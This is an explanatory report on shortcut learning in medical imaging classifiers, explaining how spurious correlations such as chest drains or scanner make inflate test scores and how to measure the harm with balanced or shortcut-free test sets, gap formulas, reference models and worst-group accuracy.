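# Measuring the harm of shortcut learning in medical imaging by testing without the spurious correlation

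## Shortcuts in medical images and why ordinary test scores hide them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or an MRI slice, and outputs a probability that the scan shows a particular disease. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them on thousands of scans labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", for example, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The algorithm will use anything in the image that improves the match, whether or not a radiologist would regard it as evidence. Suppose most of the training patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain visible on the X-ray. A network that detects drains will match the labels well, but it will tend to miss untreated patients, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis.

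Researchers call this shortcut learning. The usual reference for the term is the perspective article *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The article grouped under one name failures that different fields had discussed as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces). One of its examples was a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals.

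### Training, testing and the usual scores

Developers usually divide their labelled scans at random into three sets. They fit the network on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the test set until the end to estimate how the finished model will do on new scans. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes the work as a loop in which developers train the model, check it on the validation set, change the data or the model, and repeat until the results are good enough. Careful teams divide the data by patient rather than by scan, so that X-rays of the same person never end up in different sets.

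Common test scores measure different things. For example, a model might estimate the probability of pneumonia in each of 1,000 test X-rays, 100 of which show the disease. The developer picks a threshold and counts every probability above it as positive. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 cases that the model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of the 100 diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of the 900 healthy cases that it clears. A model that clears everyone has 90% accuracy and 100% specificity but zero sensitivity, so a clinician can learn little from accuracy alone when a disease is rare.

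Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. Halving all of that model's probabilities would make them wrong but leave its AUROC unchanged. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for oncologists, advises against clinical use of a model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated and brings no net benefit over existing practice.

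### Shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and shift

A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and it may stop predicting the label elsewhere. The chest drain is a shortcut that is useful in training because drains are statistically associated with the label "collapsed lung". This association is called a spurious correlation.

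The correlation is a property of the data, and a model may or may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction for scanners and hospitals. An analyst may be able to identify the scanner from a network's internal representation of an image, but this does not show that the diagnosis depends on the scanner. Reliance on a shortcut is the extent to which the model's output changes with the shortcut when the disease evidence stays the same.

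In the strict causal sense, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlated. Kooi gives the example of two sites that supply chest CT scans. Site A has only Siemens scanners and site B only Philips, and more people smoke near site A, so lung nodules associated with smoking are more common there. The site is the confounder because it makes scanner brand and nodule type correlated in the pooled data, although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use the word loosely for the shortcut itself, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping it for the common cause.

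Distribution shift means that the data a model processes in use differ statistically from the data it learned from. They may come from other patients, other machines, or the same ones in different proportions. Shift makes shortcuts fail, but it can also lower a score when no shortcut is involved. Kooi imagines a model that finds every diseased case on one manufacturer's machines but only half of them on another's. If 90% of the test set comes from the first manufacturer, sensitivity is 95%. In a hospital with the opposite mix, it would be 55%, because the model was always weak on the second manufacturer's machines.

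### How shortcuts get into medical data

Some spurious correlations come from medical practice, and others from how a dataset is assembled. Chest drains are an example of the first kind. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax (air around the lung, which makes it collapse), so drains will accompany the disease in most hospitals, and researchers have since measured how much they inflate scores. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a correlation may hold everywhere and still make a model useless for the patients who matter.

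Scanners and hospital routines create shortcuts that are harder to anticipate. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had taken a portable chest X-ray, and it was right on all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. They found out why only afterwards, when they inspected the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward patients and 32.8% of the emergency patients, so the make of the machine carried some information about the diagnosis even within a single hospital.

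Text on the image can also act as a shortcut. Radiographers mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a small letter or metal token, and the style of these markers varies from place to place. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built COVID-19 detectors the way several published ones had been built, taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the collections coincided with the diagnosis. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other one lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

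A model can also use the patient's orientation as a shortcut. In the standard view, X-rays cross the chest from back to front, while portable bedside machines send them from front to back. Sicker patients get the bedside machine, so the front-to-back view usually goes with more disease. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) found the reverse in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford that researchers often train on. In that dataset, 2.1% of front-to-back images had pneumonia labels, compared with 3.9% of back-to-front images. A model that learned this association would apply it in a typical hospital, where the opposite association holds.

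Patient demographics can also serve as shortcuts. According to Janizek and colleagues, the hip-fracture classifier in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) used the patient's age and gender, along with the scanner model and the hospital department. Age may well be related to fracture risk, but it doesn't show whether the patient has a fracture, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew it.

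Cropping out a marker is not enough to hide which hospital an X-ray came from, because the identifying signs are spread over most of the image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) into 49 regions each and found that, on average, about 36 of the 49 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. These signs may come from image compression or some detail of processing, and a human reader would probably never notice them.

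### Two manufacturers

Kooi's tutorial illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A developer trains a model to tell disease 1 from disease 2. In the training data, every scan of disease 1 comes from a machine made by manufacturer A, and every scan of disease 2 comes from one made by manufacturer B. The two machines produce visibly different images, for instance in average brightness, and are far easier to tell apart than the diseases. The model therefore learns to predict disease 1 for scans from A and disease 2 for scans from B, and it classifies the training set perfectly.

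Two tests of the model each use 200 new scans, 100 of each disease. The first keeps the same distribution of machines as in training, and the second splits each disease's scans evenly between the manufacturers.

| Test set | Disease 1 on A | Disease 1 on B | Disease 2 on A | Disease 2 on B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Split evenly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

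In the second test, the model correctly classifies only the 50 scans of disease 1 from machine A and the 50 scans of disease 2 from machine B, which is no better than random guessing. The model could never recognise either disease, but the first test could not show this because a model that did recognise them would also have scored 100%.

A network can tell real machines apart by their images even when the machines are the same make. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four photoacoustic imaging devices of the same model, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. They found that each device left its own traces, including differences in sensor noise and laser energy. After they corrected the visible artefacts, a network could still tell two of the devices apart with an AUROC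 of 1.0, and with 0.98 from patches 3 millimetres square.

They then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data in which device and disease were moderately correlated. These classifiers did well only on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, and their AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. Classifiers trained on uncorrelated data had a steady AUROC across all the test sets. This real case is less extreme than Kooi's, because the correlation is partial and the devices look identical from the outside, but the score still depended on how devices were paired with patients in the test set.

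### Why the random split does not help

A random split is meant to catch overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of individual training images, and its test score drops because these do not recur in the held-out scans. A shortcut does recur there, so the split does not expose it. If 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in a collection show a drain, a random split preserves roughly that proportion in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient does not solve this, because the test patients have drains as often as the training patients.

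More data of the same kind does not help either. In Kooi's example, the model would score 100% on 200 scans with the training arrangement, and the same on 200,000. A bigger test set narrows the margin of error, but the score still measures performance only where the correlation holds. Geirhos and colleagues argue that enlarging the training set does not solve the problem, because systematic biases persist in very large collections.

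A toy task illustrates the underlying difficulty. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and testing on a random split of the same data cannot show which one it used, because all three give the right answers. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects around.

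Zech and colleagues found the same thing with patients in their pneumonia study. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other cases came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Their trained network reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test cases alone and 0.733 on the NIH cases alone. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and Zech and colleagues think the network probably used that information on the pooled set. The 0.931 still met the ordinary standard for a test score, because none of the test patients had appeared in the training data.

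When the validation set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, developers who use it to choose their final model are in effect selecting for the shortcut. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) arranged breast MRI data so that, in both sets, all tumour images came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all tumour-free images from scanners of another. They kept the models with the best validation accuracy, 99%. On randomly selected test patients, without this arrangement, the same models scored 52% and 55%.

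To expose a shortcut that a random split hides, the tester keeps the model unchanged, alters the test data so that the shortcut no longer carries any information about the label, and measures the score again. Janizek and colleagues report that when Badgeley and colleagues rebalanced their test set for the patient and hospital variables, their hip-fracture classifier did no better than random guessing. The generalisation gap is the drop from the ordinary test score to the score without the correlation.

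## Defining and calculating the gap

The gap is the difference between a model's scores on two test sets. It measures the effect of the shortcut only if the sets are alike except in how often the shortcut accompanies the disease. If the second set also contains fainter disease or images from older scanners, those will lower the score too. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) states this condition mathematically.

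### Changing only the correlation

X is the image, Y is the disease label and V is the shortcut label, where Y and V are each 0 or 1. In the chest drain example, Y = 1 means the patient has a pneumothorax and V = 1 means a drain is visible. The developer knows V for the training images, but the finished model receives only the image.

Makar and colleagues assume that the disease (Y) and the shortcut (V) each leave traces in the image. They write X* for the traces of the disease, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung, and assume that some formula, which nobody has to know, would recover X* exactly from the image. Y and V are correlated in the training distribution P_s (s for "source") because of an unobserved third factor, such as where the images came from.

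They then consider every distribution obtained from P_s by changing only P(V | Y), the proportions of diseased and healthy patients who have the shortcut. The prevalence of the disease and the appearance of drains and diseased lungs stay the same. If 80% of pneumothorax patients at the training hospital have a drain, this family includes otherwise identical hospitals where 20% do, or none.

One member of the family is the unconfounded distribution, P°. Drains are as common overall in P° as in the training data, but diseased and healthy patients have them equally often. Y and V are then independent, so knowing whether a patient has a drain doesn't help predict the diagnosis. A balanced test set is a sample from P°, or from a similar distribution with a different overall share of drains.

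The framework requires that neither Y nor V causes the other. Scanner brand meets this requirement, but chest drains strictly do not, since doctors insert them because of the disease. The correlation must also be able to change from place to place. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) gives age as a counterexample. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia in general, so learning to recognise age may help a model everywhere.

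A further assumption, overlap, is that every combination of label and shortcut that would occur in P° also occurs in the source data. Kooi's case of two manufacturers violates it, because no scan of disease 1 came from machine B. So does the training set in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which had 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. Reweighting such data cannot show how a model handles an untreated pneumothorax, because the data contain no examples of one. The experimenters had to find examples of the missing combinations for their test set, which had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.

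### Risk invariance

Makar and colleagues measure performance by risk, the average loss over a distribution, using a loss function that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. A predictor is risk-invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in the family. Any model that ignores the shortcut is risk-invariant, but a risk-invariant model may still use the shortcut, because it could make different errors on patients with and without drains yet have the same average loss in both groups.

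Their Proposition 1 is that the best possible predictor on P° uses only X*, the signs of the disease, and that no risk-invariant predictor does better anywhere in the family. In P° the drain carries no information about the diagnosis, so the rest of the image cannot improve a predictor that already uses X*. This predictor's risk is also the same at every hospital in the family, because changing the number of drains does not change what the disease looks like. Any other risk-invariant predictor also has the same risk at every hospital, so to do better elsewhere it would have to do better on P°, which is impossible because the X* predictor is already the best there.

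The drain is informative on the source distribution, so an ideal predictor uses it there. Among real networks trained on limited data, one that relies somewhat on drains can outperform a poor one that ignores them, even on a balanced test set.

### The structural gap and the learning gap

Makar and colleagues split the difference between a model's training loss and its risk at a new hospital into two parts. Write R_t for the risk on the new hospital's distribution and R° for the risk on P°. Write R̂ for the average loss on the training images after weighting them to imitate P°. Then

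R_t − R̂ = (R_t − R°) + (R° − R̂).

The first bracket is the structural risk gap, and the second is the learning gap.

Overfitting lowers the loss on training images but not on new ones, and this difference shrinks as the training set grows. The structural gap instead compares the same trained model on two whole populations. The comparison doesn't use the training images, so a model that relies on the drain can have a structural gap even with unlimited training data.

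The learning gap is closer to overfitting because it compares training images with new patients. If the training data come from P°, the learning gap and overfitting are the same. Otherwise, the weighting adds another source of error. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training images are conflicting cases, half of them untreated pneumothorax and half healthy lungs with a drain. Those 50 images must carry half of the total weight to imitate P°, so the estimate depends heavily on a few patients.

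Both scores in this report's generalisation gap come from held-out images, which removes ordinary overfitting from the comparison. The gap corresponds to the structural gap with the source distribution itself as the "new hospital", but with the opposite sign, because a higher score is better and a higher risk is worse.

### The gap in accuracy

For accuracy, the gap has a simple formula when half the cases are diseased and half have the shortcut. Let p be the share of aligned cases in the source test set, which here are diseased patients with a drain and healthy patients without one. Let a be the model's accuracy on aligned cases and c its accuracy on conflicting cases. Its accuracy on the source test set is

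pa + (1 − p)c.

On a balanced test set, aligned and conflicting cases are equally common, so its accuracy is ½a + ½c. Subtracting gives

gap = (p − ½)(a − c).

The derivation relies on a and c being the same in both test sets, which is why only the correlation may change.

Suppose 95% of source cases are aligned, and the model is right on 98% of aligned cases and 60% of conflicting ones. Its source accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961. Its balanced accuracy is 0.79, so the gap is 0.171, which equals 0.45 × 0.38. On a reversed test set, with only 5% aligned cases, its accuracy is 0.619. Kooi's model is the extreme case, with p = 1, a = 1, c = 0 and a gap of 0.5.

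A tester can calculate the balanced accuracy without building a new test set by averaging the model's accuracies on the four combinations of label and shortcut. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists this average among the standard measures of robustness to spurious correlations. The existing test set needs enough cases of each combination to estimate all four accuracies.

Most test sets don't have equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. A step in one of Makar and colleagues' proofs gives the general form for risk, and the same algebra works for accuracy. If π is the prevalence of the disease, q₁ the share of diseased patients with a drain and q₀ the share of healthy patients with one, the gap is

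π(1 − π)(q₁ − q₀) × (D₁ + D₀).

D₁ is the sensitivity with a drain minus the sensitivity without one, and D₀ is the specificity without a drain minus the specificity with one.

This formula matters when the disease is rare, because a small accuracy gap is then weak reassurance. Suppose that 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, and that 80% of those patients and 5% of the others have drains. The model detects 95% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain but only 45% in patients without one. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it correctly classifies 98% of those without a drain and 50% of those with one. Removing the correlation lowers accuracy from 94.5% to 87.9%, a gap of under 7 points, although the model misses more than half of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain. The factor π(1 − π) falls from 0.25 when 50% of patients have the disease to 0.09 when 10% do and about 0.01 when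 1% do.

### Correlation strength and reliance

In the formula (p − ½)(a − c), p − ½ describes the test data and a − c describes the model. A model with a − c = 0.38 has a gap of 0.171 when 95% of test cases are aligned and 0.038 when 60% are. Different models can have the same gap. A model with a − c = 0.2 tested on 95% aligned cases has a gap of 0.09, as does a model with a − c = 0.45 tested on 70% aligned cases. The second model depends far more on the shortcut, but its source test set contained more cases in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, so its ordinary score was already lower.

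A model trained on a stronger spurious correlation usually relies on it more. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added a small square to chest X-rays and controlled how strongly it correlated with the pneumothorax label. When the square was in a fixed position, the difference in the trained network's sensitivity between aligned and conflicting cases was 0.387 at a correlation of 75%, 0.735 at 85% and 0.912 at 95%.

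The formula also works for sensitivity alone, if p is the share of diseased cases that have the shortcut. Treating Boland and colleagues' percentages as p gives sensitivity gaps of about 0.10, 0.26 and 0.41. The gap quadrupled while the factor p − ½ less than doubled, from 0.25 to 0.45, which suggests that reliance on the shortcut also grew. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used a reversed test set to benchmark methods for reducing shortcut use. The methods helped little when the training correlation was moderate, but at 95% most of them improved the AUROC by about 5–10%, presumably because there was more reliance to remove.

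For these reasons, a gap is hard to interpret without p, a and c. A hospital can use those three numbers to estimate the model's accuracy on its own patients. If 70% of its cases are aligned and its patients otherwise resemble those in the test, the model in the first example would be right on 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 86.6% of its cases.

### The gap in AUROC

The accuracy formula doesn't apply to AUROC, because AUROC is an average over pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. The shortcut may be present in both cases, only the diseased one, only the healthy one, or neither, so there are four kinds of pair. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the separate kinds. Each weight is the share of all diseased cases that belong to the diseased case's group, multiplied by the share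 of all healthy cases that belong to the healthy case's group. Their groups were demographic, but the algebra is the same for any feature, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in clinical machine learning, writes out all four terms.

The table below applies this to an invented model. In the source set, 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy patients have drains. In the balanced set, half of each group have drains. In the reversed set, 5% of diseased patients and 95% of healthy patients have them.

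| Diseased case | Healthy case | AUROC for such pairs | Source weight | Balanced weight | Reversed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 0.99 | 90.25% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Drain | Drain | 0.80 | 4.75% | 25% | 4.75% |
| No drain | No drain | 0.80 | 4.75% | 25% | 4.75% |
| No drain | Drain | 0.30 | 0.25% | 25% | 90.25% |
| **Overall AUROC** | | | **0.97** | **0.72** | **0.35** |

Only one source pair in 400 compares an untreated patient with a healthy one who has a drain, so the model's failure on such pairs hardly affects its ordinary AUROC. In the balanced set, they make up a quarter of all pairs. In a shortcut-absent test set, no patient has a drain, and the AUROC is 0.80. The gap for this model is therefore 0.25 on the balanced set and 0.17 on the shortcut-absent set.

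Pooled hospital data can be almost as lopsided. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Here the hospital is the shortcut, as the drain was in the earlier example. By their counts for the whole collection, about 73% of the possible pairs match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free one from the NIH. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and under 2% match an NIH pneumonia case with a pneumonia-free one from Mount Sinai. Ranking by hospital alone gets the 73% right and the 2% wrong, and it ties on the rest. Counting ties as half right gives an AUC of about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that they measured.

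By the same weights, their network must have ordered about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach a pooled AUROC of 0.931, given its scores of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals. Getting every pair of the rarest kind wrong instead of right would have lowered the pooled score by less than 0.02.

Reporting separate AUROCs for patients with and without the shortcut is not enough, because neither measures how the model ranks patients in one group against patients in the other. Suppose a model adds the same amount to the score of every image that shows a drain. The order within each group stays the same, so neither AUROC changes, but healthy patients with drains can now outrank untreated patients with collapsed lungs. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues described this pattern in software that rates online comments for toxicity, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with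 Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). If all comments that mention a particular group of people get higher scores, harmless comments about that group can outrank toxic comments about something else. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns against comparing AUROCs between patient groups for the same reason.

Kallus and Zhou found a mild medical example in a cardiac risk score. Its AUROC was 0.768 both among women and among the other patients, but when they paired positive cases from one group with negative cases from the other, it was 0.795 in one direction and 0.737 in the other. Ordinary AUROC software can calculate these cross-group figures if the tester gives it only the diseased cases from one group and the healthy cases from the other.

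### Shortfall against a reference model

The gap measures how much of a model's ordinary score depended on the correlation. Because some diagnoses are hard to make from an image, the gap can't establish how well the model could have done without the shortcut. That requires a reference model with the same design, trained without the spurious correlation. The shortfall is the reference model's score minus the examined model's score on the same correlation-free test set.

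In the first accuracy example, the model scored 0.961 on the source set and 0.79 on the balanced set, a gap of 0.171. Suppose a reference model scores 0.88 on both. The shortfall on the balanced set is then 0.09. The remaining 0.081 of the gap is the amount by which the examined model's source-set score exceeded what the reference could achieve from the signs of disease. Training on better data would recover the 0.09 but should not be expected to recover the 0.081.

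Ranking models by gap alone can favour a bad one, as happened in an experiment by Makar and colleagues. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in CheXpert X-rays after removing many of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. The networks could then use the patient's sex as a shortcut. The researchers tested each network on data with this correlation and on data without it.

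| Training method | AUROC with correlation | AUROC without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Rare combinations weighted more heavily | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Weighting plus a penalty for encoding sex | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rex, an earlier method for invariance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Rex had by far the smallest gap but was close to useless on both test sets. The weighted network had the largest gap, but it did better than the standard network on the test set without the correlation. The standard network's scores varied over the five repetitions, with standard errors above 0.06, so its gap of 0.09 is uncertain.

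Boland and colleagues had a true reference model, trained on the same X-rays without any added shortcut. The networks under test were trained on images in which the shortcut always accompanied the pneumothorax label. The shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, a square in a fixed position, or a square in a varying position. The table gives AUROCs on both types of test set without the correlation.

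| Shortcut | Test set | Reference | Examined | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Balanced | 0.709 | 0.489 | 0.220 |
| Noise | Shortcut-absent | 0.754 | 0.491 | 0.263 |
| Fixed square | Balanced | 0.755 | 0.533 | 0.222 |
| Fixed square | Shortcut-absent | 0.754 | 0.599 | 0.155 |
| Moving square | Balanced | 0.752 | 0.554 | 0.198 |
| Moving square | Shortcut-absent | 0.754 | 0.704 | 0.050 |

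The network trained with the moving square had learned a fair amount about pneumothorax, and it did nearly as well as the reference when no image contained a square. On the balanced set, the squares made its scores match the diagnosis less closely. The network trained with noise performed at chance on both sets.

The noise results also show why both models must be compared on the same test. Noise lowered the reference model's AUROC from 0.754 to 0.709, although that model had never learned to associate noise with disease. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroyed useful texture. The shortfall excludes this damage to the extent that it affects both models equally, but the gap includes it as if a shortcut had caused it.

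A reference model is easy to train when the experimenter added the shortcut. If the correlation was already in the hospital's data, the developer may have to discard many aligned cases to remove it. The reference model then trains on fewer images, which lowers its score and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Differences between groups of patients

Gaps and shortfalls are averages over a whole test set, so neither shows which patients the model fails. The true-positive-rate difference measures this for diseased patients. It is the model's sensitivity (another name for true positive rate) on aligned cases minus its sensitivity on conflicting cases. If the shortcut is a chest drain, the difference is how much more likely the model is to detect a pneumothorax that doctors have already treated than one they haven't.

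This measure ignores false alarms among healthy patients, and its value for the same model can change with the threshold, which Boland and colleagues set at 0.5 throughout. Borkan and colleagues proposed a version without a threshold, which compares the scores of positive cases in two groups. If drains don't affect the scores, a random pneumothorax patient with a drain should score higher than one without a drain half the time. The proportion's distance from one half, at most 0.5 in either direction, is the average difference in sensitivity across all thresholds.

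A reference model is also useful here, because even a model that learned no shortcut may perform worse on one group. In Boland and colleagues' chest X-rays, the reference model had a true-positive-rate difference of only 0.020 for the fixed square but 0.131 for noise. In their skin lesion images, its difference for noise was 0.409. Networks trained with noise as a 75% or 85% shortcut had smaller differences, 0.253 and 0.274, perhaps because their training included noisy images. Treating any difference above zero as shortcut learning would therefore wrongly suggest that the reference model relied on the shortcut more than these networks did.

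Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and shortcut. *The Clever Hans Mirage* calls it the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. It is appealing because a model's accuracy on any mix of the four groups is a weighted average of the four accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest one. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as an equivalence between minimising the risk for the worst group and minimising it for the most unfavourable mix of groups.

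In the first accuracy example, the 60% accuracy on conflicting cases could be an average of 45% on untreated pneumothorax and 75% on healthy patients with drains. The worst-group accuracy would then be 45%, well below the 61.9% on the reversed test set. Worst-group accuracy is the right figure for someone who doesn't know which patients the model will be used on, but it is pessimistic for a hospital that rarely sees the worst group.

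Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, since it often depends on the smallest group. In the test set with 25 patients per combination, one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If a model gets 20 of the 25 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 61% to 91%. Taking the lowest of the four groups' estimates also biases the result downwards. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in all four groups would have an average worst-group accuracy of roughly 72%.

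Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. A model can be 95% accurate in every group and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. Among 100 diseased and 10,000 healthy patients, it would flag 95 correctly and 500 by mistake.

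## Finding and labelling a suspected shortcut

To compare aligned and conflicting cases, a tester has to know which images contain the shortcut. Some shortcuts, such as the make of the scanner, are already recorded. Chest drains usually are not, and a shortcut that nobody suspects has no label. The tester therefore starts with the variables that came with the images, then looks for features that were not recorded.

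### Tabulating the recorded variables

The tester lists everything recorded about each image, including the hospital, department, scanner, view, date, image size, and the patient's age and sex, and calculates how common the disease is for each value. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives such counts for PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two makes of machine. These are the figures for the paper's training set.

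| Label | Philips | Imaging Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3,190 of 34,439 (9.3%) | 3,034 of 34,683 (8.7%) |
| Pneumothorax | 219 of 34,439 (0.64%) | 29 of 34,683 (0.08%) |

The make of the machine carries almost no information about cardiomegaly, but pneumothorax is more than seven times as common in the Philips images. Each diagnosis needs its own table because a variable that is harmless for one can be a potential shortcut for another.

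Variables that are weak predictors on their own may be strong when combined. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in PadChest with a logistic regression that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view, and no image data. It reached an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. An image classifier could therefore score 0.77 for cardiomegaly without having learned anything about the heart.

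A network can only use a variable that it can detect in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each variable two scores. Utility measures how strongly the variable is associated with the label, and detectability measures how well a network can predict the variable from the image. An earlier paper on the approach, *Data AUDIT* (2023), bases both scores on mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. The procedure includes shuffle tests, which show how much association would arise by chance.

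Drenkow and colleagues applied their version to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. The year of collection and the image's height and width had the highest utility, about 0.05, with detectability between 0.86 and 0.89. Age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to read from the image (detectability 0.112). Skin colour was easier to read (0.424) but had no association with malignancy. The researchers had already resized and cropped all the images to one resolution, so the network must have picked up the original dimensions from other traces. They suggest that image size is a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic.

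An audit like this ranks suspected shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier, but it can't show that a particular classifier uses them. It also misses any feature that nobody recorded.

### Masking the diseased region

Masking can show that an image contains clues in the wrong place, even if the tester doesn't know what they are. Sourget and colleagues made four masked versions of 93,203 PadChest images, blacking out either the lungs or everything else, along either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. They trained one network on the full images and one on each masked version, then tested every network on every version.

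In the preprint *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle containing the lungs removed still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. For effusion, the network trained on full images scored 0.86 with the lungs blacked out and 0.47, slightly below chance, when only the lungs were visible.

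Effusion collects around the lungs, so some of it might remain visible outside the outline. To check whether the masked images still contained usable signs of disease, the researchers showed a sample to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible.

A high score with the lungs removed is good evidence that the rest of the image contains information about the label. A low score with only the lungs visible is harder to interpret, because the network was never trained on X-rays with hard black edges. When the full-image network was given the whole rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline, its AUROC for effusion rose from 0.47 to 0.91. The network may have been using something near the edge of the lungs, which could be a shortcut or the fluid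 itself.

Masking also fails when the shortcut lies inside the diseased region. The same team tested glaucoma classifiers on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose the disease from the optic disc. Networks given only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, and those given everything else had 0.58 or less, which looked reassuring. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the disc-only network separated the two classes perfectly. It had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

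### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

Differences in contrast and sharpness between scanners affect the lungs as much as the rest of the X-ray, so no mask can remove them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained networks specifically to detect these differences. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the network could only learn contrast. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way.

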